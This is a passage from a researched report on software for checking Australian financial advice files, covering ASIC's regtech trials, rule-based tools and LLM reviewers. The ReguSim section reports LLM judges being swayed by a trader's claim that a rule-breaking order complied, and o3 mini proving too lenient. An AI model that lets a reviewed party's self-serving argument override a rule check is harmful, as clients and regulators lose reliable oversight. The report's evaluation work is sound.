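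Dana has insurance and the adviser considers it, so the program moves through steps 1 and 2. The new policy costs more, so the program goes from step 3 to step 4, where it finds a reason, the longer payment period. It finds the two premiums at step 5 and the link to her goal at step 7, so the answer is "yes".

If the adviser leaves out the old premium, step 5 fails and the program goes to step 6, where the two-year limit counts as a reason for rejecting the old policy. The answer is still "yes", although Dana can no longer see that she will pay more than twice as much. But if Dana had no existing insurance, the program would answer "no" at step 1, even if the adviser had carefully compared five new policies.

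The tree checks that the SoA contains a reason, but not whether the reason is true, so the advice in REP 562 to insure a family that didn't exist could pass. The fault is in the test more than in the programming. Anyone who reads the seven steps can see what is missing, whereas it is much harder to see what a trained classifier has failed to learn.

### Giving the file to a large language model

Fourth Line planned to move on from this design within about a year. *Fourth Line sees executive restructure amid advice automation plan* (Siljic, 2023) reported that in May 2023 the company intended to add models such as GPT-4 so that its software could read everything "from fact-finds to file notes". Commercial tools for reviewing advice files continue to appear, including one covered in November 2026 by Professional Adviser's *Aveni launches AI tool to speed up advice compliance reviews* (2026).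 Researchers have published more detail about similar systems in related fields, such as privacy and information security, and the designs carry over fairly directly.

With an LLM, the developer can describe the task in words. A typical request contains the relevant parts of the file, the rule, a checklist of questions and instructions for formatting the answer. For each question, the developer might ask for a rating, a supporting quotation from the file with its page number, and a short explanation.

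Human reviewers already use forms like this. Reviewers using the FCA's Excel tool for assessing investment advice enter a rating, such as compliant, non-compliant or incomplete, and justify it in writing based on the client file, according to Kennedys' *FCA launches Investment Advice Assessment Tool (IAAT)*. A firm could give much the same form to an LLM, though the instructions would have to spell out what a trained reviewer takes for granted.

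*ShiJianBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment advisers' conversations with clients, gives its judging model instructions of this kind. The model must use only the material supplied, and must not assume that anyone checked suitability unless this is stated in the conversation. Certain breaches, such as urging a conservative client to borrow to invest, reduce the compliance score to zero wherever they occur in the conversation. IBM's overriding red light uses the same idea, but the developers of *ShiJianBench* could state the rule in a sentence.

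Suppose Dana's meeting notes mention an operation on her back, and the terms for her new policy, filed with the application form, exclude claims for back problems. Her old policy had no such exclusion, but the SoA says only that the new cover is "more comprehensive". SRAuditor would miss the problem because it reads only the SoA and none of its seven steps concerns exclusions. An LLM with the whole file could quote the meeting note and the exclusion, and report that the SoA fails to disclose the benefit Dana will lose, as section 947D requires it to. The earlier programs could not do this, though testing is needed to establish whether an LLM does it reliably.

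### Finding the evidence

An LLM can only use the passages it receives, so many systems first search for the relevant ones. In this design, called retrieval-augmented generation, the program cuts the documents into chunks, calculates an embedding for each, and picks the chunks whose embeddings are closest to that of the question. The LLM then answers from those chunks.

In *CTRAG*, Roman, Rafferty and Devereux (2026) describe a system of this type that they deployed as a proof of concept at a Big Four professional services firm. It checked 45 company documents against 240 "controls", each a question with guidelines for answering it. One question was whether the company assigns people roles in responding to security incidents, and the guidelines were to look for named roles and a policy review within the past 12 months. An auditor's checklist for advice files has much the same form.

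The team tried chunks of 200, 800, 1,600 and 3,000 characters. The 200-character chunks split the evidence into useless fragments. Longer chunks generally helped when the LLM received only the question and the passages, but 800-character chunks worked best once the team added worked examples to the request. The team settled on four chunks per question, so the LLM judged each control on roughly 500 words of evidence.

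That would be risky for Dana's file. A question about the consequences of switching would probably retrieve four passages of the SoA that discuss switching, and could miss the exclusion on the application form, which might not resemble the question at all. *GraphCompliance* (2025) argues more generally that similarity of meaning is not enough to collect all the evidence a regulatory judgment needs. The models in the CTRAG experiments, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are also old. Current models can take in much longer documents, so a firm may do better supplying the whole client file when it fits and keeping the search for large collections, such as product documents.

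The worked examples improved the wording of the answers and also changed how the LLM judged compliance. Company vendors often met a control through a supplier, such as a cloud provider that had the required security. The human analysts counted this as compliance, but the LLM at first did not. With a few examples in the request, the LLM followed the analysts' convention without further training. Advice reviewers have conventions too, and someone has to write them down before an LLM can follow them.

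When the LLM found no evidence either way, Roman and colleagues counted the case as a failure, reasoning that a company which meets a requirement will usually have a document to show it. This caught many failures that the system had been missing. ASIC takes a similar approach, failing a file if the adviser "had not demonstrated" compliance. But ASIC's reviewers had the file in front of them when they concluded that something was missing. A retrieval system may find no evidence because its search picked the wrong four chunks, and the adviser then fails because of a software fault. A well-designed system would search again, or read the whole file, before reporting a failure.

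### Finding the rule

The program may have to search for the rules as well. Advice reviews often don't need this search, because sections 961B, 961G, 961J and 947D are short enough to include in every request. Searching matters more when the checklist also draws on regulatory guidance, product rules and the licensee's own policies.

The difficulty is that different rules can be worded almost identically while applying to different people or products. Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, worked with 13,705 passages from the rulebooks of Abu Dhabi's financial centre. They combined a search by meaning with a search by keywords, scaling both scores so that the best passage for each question gets 1:

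combined score = 0.8 × meaning score + 0.2 × keyword score

One passage might be the closest in meaning to the question (1.0) but share few exact terms with it (0.3), while another is slightly less close in meaning (0.9) but contains the exact section number (1.0). Their combined scores are 0.86 and 0.92, so the second passage ranks first. Combining the two methods found more of the relevant passages than either method alone, but still left more than a fifth of them outside the top ten.

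The same experiments give a good reason to require quotations. When the researchers gave a model no passages, its answers scored almost as well as the full system's on an automatic measure of quality, but they cited nothing and misstated obligations. Such fluent but incorrect answers could presumably also mislead a busy reader.

Deußer and colleagues used small models because many financial institutions can't send confidential material to an outside provider. Client files raise the same problem because they contain health and financial details, so IBM's pilot kept all the SoAs inside ASIC's secure systems. A firm that keeps its files in-house today may have to use a weaker model than the best available, which makes the quality of the search more important.

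### When the quotation is right and the answer is wrong

An ordinary program can check that a quotation is genuine by searching for it in the file, but a genuine quotation can still be used to support a wrong conclusion. *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack et al., 2026) gives an example from South Korean privacy law. An agency passed 170 million facial images to 24 companies in June 2020 and published the details on its website on 20 October 2021. The law requires that people be able to see this information at any time. An LLM correctly cited the publication but concluded that the agency had complied, overlooking the 16 months between the transfer and the publication.

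Timing also matters in advice. An adviser who asks about a client's health after recommending new insurance has asked the question, but too late for the answer to inform the recommendation.

Kim and colleagues have an LLM turn the regulation into a program before it looks at any case. For each provision, the LLM writes one condition for when the provision applies, another for when someone complies with it, and its effect on other provisions, such as an exception to a general rule. It also writes a checklist of the facts the program will need. A verification step scores the draft on five criteria, including whether each question has a clear yes-or-no answer and whether the logic is complete, and sends it back for revision, by default up to ten times.

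When a case arrives, the program expands each checklist question to cover who acted, what they did, when and where. In the Korean case, this produced a question about whether the agency had disclosed the outsourcing in June 2020. The answer was no, so the program reported a violation.

Section 947D would fit this form quite well. One condition would be that the adviser recommends replacing a product, and the other that the SoA gives the required information about the switch. For Dana, the LLM would check small factual points, such as whether the old policy covered back problems and whether the SoA mentions the loss, and ordinary code would work out the result.

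This is close to SRAuditor's decision tree, except that an LLM drafts the tree and reads the file. A lawyer can still inspect the steps and object to one of them, which is the main advantage of hand-written rules. The lawyer's review remains necessary because, although the automatic verification can catch a missing exception or a muddled condition, an LLM that gets the law wrong when writing the code may well make the same mistake when checking it.

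### Which limits have gone

LLMs removed the need to label hundreds of sentences for every new indicator. The IBM team would have had to collect and label new examples to add a test for borrowing, whereas a developer can now write a question for an LLM in an afternoon. Developers still need files that people have reviewed to test the answers, but far fewer than they would need to train a classifier from scratch.

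LLMs also removed most of the need for template mappings and synonym lists. An LLM can identify "Your Objectives" and "Goals and Objectives" as the same section, and "self-managed super" as an SMSF, without either. This will be useful if a new client advice record replaces the SoA, since a system built on headings would need a new mapping and a classifier trained on old SoAs might need new examples.

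Programs also got better at comparing documents with each other. Advice RegTech's 2019 tool already compared the age, salary, assets and dependants in a fact-find with those in the SoA. That works for facts with a fixed place on a form, but it doesn't help much when the important fact is a remark in a meeting note.

Extraction is still a problem, though a smaller one. Many current models can process an image of the page, which helps with charts and handwriting, but an LLM that receives a scrambled table as text may give a confidently worded answer from the wrong column.

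Some checks don't need an LLM. In *Why responsible AI belongs inside every compliance framework* (Professional Planner, 2026), Julia Vojkovic, who co-founded a regtech company and so has an interest in the matter, writes that most findings in file reviews are process gaps, such as an overlooked disclosure, an outdated template or a missing document. A keyword rule can find a missing warning at almost no cost and will give the same answer every time. Ordinary code is also better for adding up fees or comparing dates, once an LLM has found the figures.

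## What did the Australian regulator's pilot and public trials find?

ASIC tested several of these designs in 2018 and 2019, before LLMs replaced most of them. It first hired consultants to try NLP on its own documents, then invited developers to demonstrate their programs in public. The programs read documents quickly and found some kinds of missing information. It is much less clear whether the programs could tell good advice from bad, because the trials on advice produced no published comparison with human reviewers' verdicts.

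### The 2018 tender

In February 2018, ASIC published a list of problems it hoped NLP could help with, including reviewing client files. It wanted software to read more files than its staff could and use key risk indicators to choose which ones to investigate, according to IDM's *ASIC wants to talk a new language with NLP*. ASIC planned four-month pilots starting in May, which would also help its staff develop their skills, according to iTnews' *ASIC eyes AI to crack down on dodgy financial practices*. It received about 30 applications, Nikolova reported in *ASIC embraces regtech, conducts natural language processing trials*.

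ASIC went ahead with five trials. In one, consultants tried to measure compliance risks in SoAs, and in another they tried to do the same for product disclosure statements, which describe financial products to buyers. Two more extracted information from prospectuses and from companies' announcements to the stock exchange. The fifth looked for advertisements that broke the rules.

### The IBM pilot

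The trial on SoAs was almost certainly the IBM pilot that produced the six indicators. Sherchan and colleagues don't name the agency they worked with, but they say it enforces Australia's company and financial services laws and reviews client files to monitor the quality of advice. They suggest it could use the system to refine its "targeting of client file reviews", a phrase that also appears in IDM's account of ASIC's tender. They also say the agency later created a symposium on how regtech could improve compliance in the financial industry, and ASIC held a symposium on advice files in August 2019.

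The pilot ran from July to September 2018. Workshops of one or two days each produced the six indicators, and IBM's researchers then had five weeks to build and test models for all of them. The deadline was deliberately tight because the agency wanted to know whether anyone could build such models quickly.

The agency supplied 200 SoAs from various financial institutions and kept them inside its secure systems. Several of its employees worked alongside the researchers to learn how to build the models.

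The researchers tested each model on examples they had kept out of its training. They then ran a separate set of SoAs through all the models and delivered the ratings in a spreadsheet, because the auditors already knew how to use one.

Sherchan and colleagues report no accuracy figures for either step, and they don't say how many examples they tested the models on or whether the auditors agreed with the ratings. Even a good score would have been hard to interpret, because the SoAs came from SMSF advice, and 91% of the SMSF advice files in REP 575 failed. If the pilot's sample was similar, only about 18 of the 200 SoAs were compliant, too few to reliably measure how often the program raised false alarms.

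Sherchan and colleagues concluded that the pilot "demonstrated the feasibility of automated review of a large number of SoAs". ASIC (2018) was more cautious in slides for a forum with regtech firms that December. It called the results of its five trials promising and said the work on prospectuses and company announcements had given its teams useful insights, but it listed the attempts to flag risky SoAs and product disclosure statements as areas for further development. All the trials had faced a shortage of data, a lack of labelled examples and problems with IT infrastructure.

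Both assessments could be right, since a program can process many SoAs without reliably picking out the bad ones. The trials that went best involved finding facts defined in advance. ASIC commissioner John Price (2018) similarly said in a speech that November, *Financial regulation in a digital world*, that NLP was great for "simple, clearly defined tasks" but could not replace human judgement.

### Twenty invented clients

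In August 2018, the Australian government gave ASIC just over A$6 million to promote regtech. ASIC used some of it to hold three public symposia in 2019, on credit advertisements, advice files and insurance sales calls. Crennan (2019) opened the *ASIC Regtech Financial Advice Files Symposium* in Sydney on 22 August and noted that customers had by then received A$119.7 million in compensation for non-compliant advice.

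ASIC made up its 20 client files, about 60 documents in all, for this event. The clients had names like Wilma Flintstone, Mary Poppins and Cruella de Ville. Using invented clients avoided the privacy problem that had kept IBM's researchers inside a secure environment, and let every developer work on the same files.

In its May problem statement, ASIC promised to supply "ground truth" data with the files, meaning known facts about each file that developers could check their results against. It expected about ten demonstrators. By August the plan was more modest. In its slides for the event, ASIC did not mention ground truth and warned that the dataset was "not intended for assessing compliance". Its selection panel would consider innovation, the potential to handle large numbers of files, and whether the presentation had a visual element. Accuracy was not an explicit criterion, although ASIC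 suggested that developers assess their own results.

ASIC chose six demonstrators: Advice RegTech, Flexprod, IBM Research, Iress, K&L Gates and TIQK.

### What the demonstrators built

Advice RegTech showed a tool called SAMI, which checked each file against a set of compliance questions and linked every answer to a risk. It then combined the risks under headings such as the customer, the adviser and the process. In one file, it found fee errors, incorrect calculations and contradictions between documents. In another, it found missing signatures, an incorrect risk profile and no discussion of alternatives. Reviewers could override its ratings, and the system recorded each override.

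These are useful things to find, but the risk ratings are less convincing. Every rating on the company's summary slide is high or medium, apart from one marked "n/a". The ratings may be right, since ASIC could have filled the files with problems. But the slide doesn't show that SAMI could recognise a sound file, which it would have to do to save a reviewer any reading.

Iress, which makes the XPlan advice software, combined the files with other data about the adviser. *Data-driven continuous compliance* (Frith and Stafford, 2019) describes a system in which one program extracted facts from the documents and another, called Lumen, applied rules to them. Lumen also used client feedback and the adviser's overall risk record. Depending on the result, the licensee could approve the SoA, send it back or refer the adviser for investigation. Lumen was already in commercial use, monitoring more than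 2,000 advisers at seven or more licensees, though it isn't clear from the slides how much of the new document analysis those licensees had.

The Iress system raised about 384 alerts about incomplete or inconsistent data, or about 19 per file if they all came from ASIC's 20 files. It raised far fewer about the advice itself: at least 11 where the client's tolerance for risk didn't match the risk profile, six where the client's goals were inconsistent, and nine where the advice seemed to serve the adviser's commercial interests. IBM's indicators didn't cover conflicts of interest. Frith and Stafford don't say how many of the Iress alerts were correct, but they note that making them precise would take time and testing on past cases.

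Flexprod Industries entered a prototype that one developer wrote in the evenings over about five weeks. It extracted the data from all of a client's documents in four seconds. The developer then used 24 statements of advice (SoAs), two of which failed, to train a classifier to judge whether an SoA properly disclosed the client's goals. On one run, the classifier achieved 100% precision, recall and accuracy.

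Over repeated runs its accuracy was 91.7%. A program that passed every SoA without reading it would have had the same accuracy, because it would have been right about 22 of the 24. The developer told the audience that a dataset this small couldn't provide "any real result".

ASIC did not publish an account of what each firm built, and less is known about K&L Gates, a law firm, and TIQK, a software company. TIQK had a commercial product for the same task, which searched an SoA for evidence that the adviser had acted in the client's best interests and reported a risk if the evidence was missing, according to Money Management's *TIQK rolls out automated best interest duty test*. TIQK's chief executive, Steve Thomson, said that consumers would ultimately "be able to feel safe" in the knowledge that their advice was in their best interest. IBM made a similar promise, and fulfilling either would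 require more than finding the right statements in an SoA.

### IBM's results

IBM's slides contain the most detailed results on ASIC's files. By then the team had trained a new version of its system on 202 anonymised SoAs from Promontory rather than the 200 from the pilot. It tested three indicators: whether the advice addressed the client's goals, whether it dealt with insurance, and whether the adviser had considered the client's later position.

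Chen and colleagues reported that the system took an average of 143 seconds per SoA, compared with 2 to 6 hours for a manual review. That is about 50 to 150 times faster. At those rates, 1,000 SoAs would take the system about 40 hours and human reviewers at least 2,000 hours.

The comparison is not quite fair because the slides describe the 143 seconds as a "complete review", when the system answered three narrow questions about one document in the client file. The time saved in practice would depend on how much of the review a person still had to do.

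For the goals indicator, the team listed the subjects the system found in each SoA beside ASIC's own description of the advice, and concluded that they matched. Many do match, including those for Katniss Ye, whose file was about the transition to retirement. The system found that subject along with debt and insurance. But it found no subjects for Timothy Dixon, who wanted to invest through a wrap account (a platform that holds several investments together), and only "banking" for Anthea Saint and Lou Burns, who wanted a personal investment. Even a perfect match would show only that the system had recognised the subjects, not that the adviser's recommendations met the client's goals.

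The results for projections are harder to explain. ASIC wanted the programs to detect a lack of "clear and concise projections" because it had named this as a risk. All 20 SoAs passed IBM's text test, and according to the slide, they all "exhibit evidence of client's financial projection". Yet the table classifier, which left 95% of the tables in the "other" category, found no projections.

The classifier may have missed the projection tables, or the advisers may have presented their projections in charts or sentences. Or the SoAs may have contained no real projections, since the text test didn't require any figures. In that case, the system passed 20 documents that had the fault ASIC was looking for. Reading the 20 SoAs would settle the question, but IBM's slides include no such check.

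ASIC's files were also shorter than the documents used to train the system, averaging about 230 sentences and 24 tables each, compared with about 330 and 42. Chen and colleagues noted that ASIC's files were less detailed and lacked the training documents' explicit discussions of insurance. When the system found no insurance advice in one of ASIC's SoAs, the cause might have been a failing that ASIC planted, an unintended omission by whoever invented the file, or a classifier error.

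### How ASIC described the results

ASIC reported in *Regtech Initiatives 2018–19* (REP 653), published in December 2019, that the demonstrators had identified a range of potential compliance issues in the advice files. It called the presentations promising but said it could not verify the results in such a limited trial. Some demonstrators had struggled with PDFs, tables and images in the short time available. Some had also added hundreds of real SoAs to their systems to show how they would look for misconduct across a large collection.

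The report's summary calls the findings "clear and valid", based on what the firms presented. But the finding it lists for advice is that demonstrators had identified potential breaches of mandatory disclosure requirements, which are the most rule-like part of advice law. The summary does not claim that any program could judge whether an adviser had met the best interests duty.

Other statements from ASIC gave a much stronger impression than the report supports. A month after the event, its chair, James Shipton, said in his opening statement to the next symposium that the six firms had shown how their technology could "quickly identify poor financial advice", indicate the effect on consumers and reach conclusions about how to respond (*ASIC regtech voice analytics symposium*, 2019). ASIC's media release about REP 653 also left out the warning that nobody had verified the results.

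### The advertising trial

Three weeks before the advice symposium, ASIC held a similar event on advertising. It gave five demonstrators an explanation of the rules and 180 advertisements for credit products, including web banners, billboards, and television and radio spots. Their programs looked for missing legal information and for words such as "lowest", "cheapest" and "guaranteed", as Dastoor (2019) reported in *Regtech demonstration shows future of compliance*.

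Most demonstrators said they could accurately detect potential breaches of mandatory disclosure requirements in around 90% of cases. One such breach was a missing comparison rate, a figure that combines a loan's interest with most of its fees. Software is well suited to this check because an advertisement either includes the rate or doesn't. ASIC hadn't fully checked these results either, but it thought there was a reasonable basis for believing the programs could find these relatively simple breaches.

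The 90% appears to measure recall. ASIC gives no figure for precision, so the programs may also have flagged many compliant advertisements. If 40 of the 180 advertisements lacked a required statement, a program that found 36 of them would have 90% recall. But if it also flagged 36 compliant advertisements, half of its warnings would be wrong.

The demonstrators also showed programs that looked for misleading advertising. Whether an advertisement is misleading depends on the overall impression it gives. The demonstrators couldn't say how accurate the programs were, because the programs had few examples to learn from and people could disagree about the right answers. Shipton nevertheless said that they had "successfully identified misleading and deceptive conduct".

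The figure doesn't apply well to advice. An advertisement is short, and the programs tested rules about what appears on it. The closest equivalent in an SoA is checking for a missing warning or a missing statement of switching costs. Identifying most of the failings in ASIC's file reviews required a judgement about the client's circumstances, and even the advertising trial produced no accuracy figure for that kind of judgement.

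### The sales-call trial

ASIC's trial on life insurance calls had the strongest design of the three. ASIC staff had listened to 1,710 recorded sales calls for an earlier investigation, which found that some salespeople had pressured customers or misled them about the cover. ASIC gave the recordings to three firms, Call Journey, Daisee and Deloitte, and compared their results with its own.

The firms tried two approaches. One turned speech into text and applied rules to the words. The other analysed features of the speaker's voice, such as tone, speed and pauses, for signs of emotion. To save time, the firms used their standard products with little adaptation. ASIC gave them 23 calls that its staff had reviewed and a guide to the misconduct it was looking for.

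Text analysis did better, at least on simple misconduct such as omitted information or clearly misleading statements. It also showed some potential for detecting pressure selling. Tone analysis had limited success, and ASIC concluded that a proper test would need thousands of hours of high-quality audio. The recordings covered about nine years, and many of the older ones were poor. Call Journey (2019) agreed that most were of poor quality but said it could still get "okay to good" output from them.

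ASIC's slides on the findings (2019) sort the misconduct by how hard it is to detect. The easiest group includes emotional language, missing warnings and missing explanations of exclusions. The next group, which needs more complex rules, includes bundling products and dominating the customer. The hardest group, where the evidence is mostly on the customer's side of the call, includes vulnerability, a lack of understanding, and "gratuitous concurrence", when someone says yes to a question regardless of whether they understand or agree.

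Even the easier cases can depend on context. In an example from *ASIC RegTech Voice Analytics Symposium* by Daisee's chief executive, Kimber (2019), the program marked the phrase "children cope", 3 minutes and 36 seconds into a call, as playing on the customer's emotions. That might be right, but a salesperson could use the same words to answer a worried parent's question. Because the program gives the exact time, a reviewer can listen to that part of the call and decide.

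ASIC wanted to know whether the software could replicate work that had taken several staff many months. Barbara Buettner, an ASIC senior manager, answered with a "qualified yes", according to iTnews' *ASIC plan for AI snoops on insurance calls strains hearing*. She said the tools had replicated a lot of the team's work but were better at detecting some kinds of misconduct than others. REP 653 doesn't say how often the tools and the staff agreed, although ASIC had compared the two. It says the technology was not ready to replace existing monitoring.

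### Why the advice trials settled so little

| Trial | Material | Check on the results | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM pilot, 2018 | 200 real SoAs | Examples kept out of training | None |
| Credit advertisements, 2019 | 180 advertisements | No complete check by ASIC | About 90% for simple breaches, according to most demonstrators |
| Advice files, 2019 | 20 synthetic client files | No check by ASIC | None, except Flexprod's test on 24 SoAs |
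| Sales calls, 2019 | 1,710 real calls | ASIC's earlier manual review | No figures; better on simple misconduct |

The advice symposium could show that a program was able to open a file, extract facts from it and present them usefully. It also revealed practical problems that developers would face with real files, such as extracting tables from PDFs. But it could not establish how often any program was right, because the demonstrators chose which results to present and ASIC had no published set of correct verdicts to compare them with.

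Correct verdicts would have helped only a little, because there were only 20 files. If a program had judged 18 of them correctly, its accuracy on similar files could plausibly have been from 68% to 99% (a 95% confidence interval). That range would apply only to other invented files. Real client files are longer and messier, and they contain failings that advisers actually made.

ASIC's December 2018 slides include early ideas for a better test at the event, which would have used its past analysis of advice, including SoAs, and material from real client files. REP 562 and REP 575 alone had produced verdicts on 450 files, enough for a serious comparison between software and reviewers. The slides mention one obstacle, redacting personal data. Redacting hundreds of files would have been a lot of work, and removing too much could have deleted the facts about health, family and money that a reviewer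 needs.

The choice made sense for ASIC's purpose, which was to encourage firms to develop and use regtech. ASIC had deliberately picked difficult problems and described the trials as separate from its supervision of firms. It could also compare software with its own reviewers when it had suitable records, as it did in the sales-call trial, but it does not seem to have published a similar comparison for advice. Its *Regtech initiatives and programs* page lists later trials on lending, prospectuses and other subjects, but no second trial on advice files.

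## How accurate are the tools when compared with human reviewers?

ASIC's trials left this question open, but a test of SRAuditor, the program with handwritten rules, partly answers it. Kang and colleagues ran the program on 200 real SoAs, 100 from each of the Midwinter and XPlan templates. Financial advisers answered the same questions by hand, and the team treated the advisers' answers as correct. Measured against those answers, SRAuditor had the following accuracy on the six easy and medium questions.

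| Question | Midwinter | XPlan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the SoA advise on an SMSF? | 96% | 94% | 95% |
| Does it cover only insurance? | 96% | 93% | 95% |
| Is the main content in the first ten pages? | 95% | 97% | 96% |
| Does the scope of advice show that the client's interests came first? | 74% | 66% | 70% |
| Does the adviser recommend a strategy before a product? | 93% | 89% | 91% |
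| If the client pays an ongoing fee, does the SoA offer ongoing reviews? | 89% | 91% | 90% |

The program did best on the questions that matter least for compliance. An adviser can recommend an SMSF, or put the main content on page 12, without breaching any duty. The question about the client's interests is the closest to the legal duty, and the program answered it incorrectly for 60 of the 200 SoAs. In many of these, the experts answered "yes" and the program "no", so a reviewer relying on the program would have spent time on documents that didn't have that problem.

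In Kang and colleagues' results, SRAuditor's accuracy on the six easy and medium questions averaged 89.5%, or 93.4% without the question about the client's interests. Only the question about the first ten pages scored above 95%. These results don't support their conclusion that SRAuditor was over 95% accurate on the easy and medium questions.

### The hard questions

The two hard questions were whether the adviser compared the recommended strategy with alternatives, and whether the SoA shows that the strategy is better than those alternatives. The team tested both questions on 40 SoAs, 20 from each template, and scored insurance and superannuation separately. Average accuracy on the first question was 98% for insurance and 100% for superannuation. On the second, it was about 85% for insurance and 87% for superannuation.

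Some of the figures behind these averages can't be right. With 20 documents, every score should be a multiple of 5%, yet the results for Midwinter include 96%, 94% and 86%. Kang and colleagues say that the 96% reflects a single wrong answer, but one error in 20 gives 95%. One error rounds to 96% only in a sample of 23 to 28 documents. The discrepancy is small, and the team may have miscounted the sample, but it is a reason not to read much into the exact percentages.

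The size of the sample matters more, because a small sample makes the accuracy estimate less certain. If the program got 34 of 40 documents right, or 85%, its accuracy on similar documents could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 94%. The program scored higher on the hard questions than on some of the easier ones, and Kang and colleagues attributed this to having fewer documents, but a small sample doesn't raise accuracy. The team also had expert answers for managed funds and for each hard question as a whole, but published neither result.

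Fourth Line, the compliance company that planned to use SRAuditor, funded the work and supplied the SoAs. The project's two advisers, commercial lawyer and law professor all worked for Fourth Line. Kang and colleagues don't say whether they wrote the rules using the same 200 documents they tested the program on. If they did, the results would overstate how well it performs on new documents. But they published a result for each question, including the poor one, which is more than most developers in this field have done.

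### What accuracy hides

The team published only the accuracy figures. They calculated accuracy from counts of hits, misses and false alarms, but left out the counts because they considered accuracy sufficient for yes-or-no answers.

A high accuracy score doesn't establish that a tool finds breaches, as Flexprod's 91.7% showed. For the last question in the table, a "no" means the client is paying an ongoing fee for reviews that the SoA doesn't offer. If 20 of the 200 SoAs had this fault, SRAuditor could have scored its 90% without finding any of them. It surely did better than that, since its rules search for the relevant section, but the published figure doesn't show how much better.

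IBM's system, which went through a regulator's pilot, has less public evidence of accuracy than SRAuditor. The team's 2019 paper on matching goals to recommendations should be the best source on the system's goals indicator, but Yiapanis and colleagues call the review "comprehensive, accurate and efficient" in the abstract without giving a figure. By 2020 the team had 400 SoAs to build and validate its models on. Sherchan and colleagues describe the models in their paper from that year but give no scores for them.

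### LLMs against legal experts

Researchers have since tested LLMs on several kinds of compliance work, though not on client files with reviewers' verdicts. The test closest in form, *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), covers the European Union's AI Act. It uses 120 excerpts from the technical documents that a company might write to show that its AI system complies with an article of the Act. Like an SoA, such a document is written by the party under review to make its own case.

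Three people with legal training scored each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely), and ten LLMs did the same. The researchers compared each model with the median expert score using weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

weighted kappa = 1 − (actual disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a kappa of 0.863 and GPT-5 reached 0.849, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. This kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two scores, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. Gemini was within one point of the experts' median on 113 of the 120 excerpts.

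These are good results, and the models are more than a year old. But the task was easier than an advice review. Another LLM wrote the excerpts, following instructions on whether and how the system should breach the article, and each excerpt concerned only one article. A client file reviewer must apply several duties at once, and the evidence of a breach may be in a different document from the advice. Scoring within one point is also a lenient standard, because the difference between 3 and 4 might decide whether a file passes.

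Some of the models were too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini gave a higher score than the experts on 54.2% of the excerpts and a lower one on only 1.7%. A file reviewer this lenient would pass a lot of bad advice. Telling GPT-4o, another lenient model, to be "harsh" and "critical" reduced its leniency but made its scores worse on every other measure, so a firm can't rely on sterner instructions to fix the problem.

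### When the file argues its own case

An SoA argues for a recommendation as well as recording it, and the argument might sway a checking program. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *ReguSim* on much newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable. They asked LLMs to judge whether orders that another LLM had placed in a simulated stock market were acceptable. Ordinary code determined whether each order broke the market's rules.

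Claude Fable accepted more of the orders that the code had rejected when it could also read the trader's reasons. One trader in the simulation noted that a share price had risen 15.4%, above the 10% daily limit, and then stated that the order complied with all the rules. The adviser in REP 562 who recommended the expensive insurance did much the same. Explicitly instructing Claude Fable to check the order reduced its error, and anyone building an advice tool can easily add such an instruction.

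In a separate test, the LLMs looked for market manipulation in 900 trading records. A conventional classifier, trained on another 900 labelled records and given the same evidence, beat all of them. Some of the traders' names also hinted at their roles, which helped the LLMs. Replacing the names with neutral ones lowered the LLMs' F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by 8 to 18 percentage points. Synthetic advice files could contain similar clues.

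An LLM reviewer may also repeat errors that LLMs make when giving advice. *One Size Fits None* (2026) describes LLMs that based investment advice mostly on how much risk the client said they would accept, giving little weight to age, income, when the client would need the money, or how easily the client could access it. The paper is about giving advice rather than checking it, but a reviewer with the same bias could approve a portfolio that matched a client's stated risk tolerance, even if it was unsuitable because the client was about to retire.

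### Many small judgements

A file review consists of many separate checks, and a program that is good at each can still make at least one mistake in most files. In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave LLMs synthetic customer service conversations and a set of company rules. For each turn by the service agent, the LLM had to identify the rule that applied and say whether the agent had broken it.

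In the 122 insurance conversations, GPT-5 caught 83.9% of the violations and GPT-4o caught 54.9%. GPT-5 also handled 91.9% of the compliant turns correctly, but it got every turn right in only 30% of the conversations. An average conversation had about 18 turns, of which 14 were compliant, so an 8% error rate on the compliant turns alone means about one mistake per conversation.

The test was deliberately hard. The researchers kept only violations that another LLM had missed, and they marked the model wrong on a compliant turn if it picked the wrong rule, even when it correctly found no violation. An advice tool wouldn't need to be perfect to be useful, but one that answers 40 questions about each file and gets 95% of them right will make about two mistakes per file, and the reviewer won't know which answers are wrong.

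Yang and colleagues also trained a small model on conversations from their pipeline, and it beat the leading general models, even in industries that were not in its training data. In *FinGuard* (2026), a small model specialised in Chinese financial regulation similarly outperformed much larger general models on expert-labelled queries and responses. An advice firm with enough reviewed files might therefore gain from training its own model, although few firms have that many.

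LLMs may still be weaker than people at long rule-based reviews. *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents* (2026) tested them on Chinese national standards documents with planted errors. Existing LLMs remained "limited in rule-intensive document review", though a purpose-built system narrowed the gap with expert reviewers.

### Right for the wrong reason

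A program can score well without applying the rule. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) gave five LLMs up to 200 cases from each of 20 areas of regulation and platform policy. The four general-purpose models were 90% to 92% accurate. When the researchers deleted the rule from the request and asked again, only 5% to 8% of those models' verdicts changed, and their accuracy changed by no more than four percentage points.

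Reversing the rule, by changing "must" to "must not", made little more difference. The models were fairly small and old, with Llama 3.3 70B the largest, and a newer model might follow the rule more closely. Sadhu and colleagues think many of the cases were easy because they could be answered from the facts alone. 90% accuracy on a test like this doesn't show that a model would notice if the rule changed.

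Rules on financial advice change, as ASIC's guidance on minimum SMSF balances has. A model trained on years of commentary about small funds might keep marking them down regardless of the current checklist. A licensee can test for this fairly easily by changing the rule, running the same files again and counting how many verdicts change.

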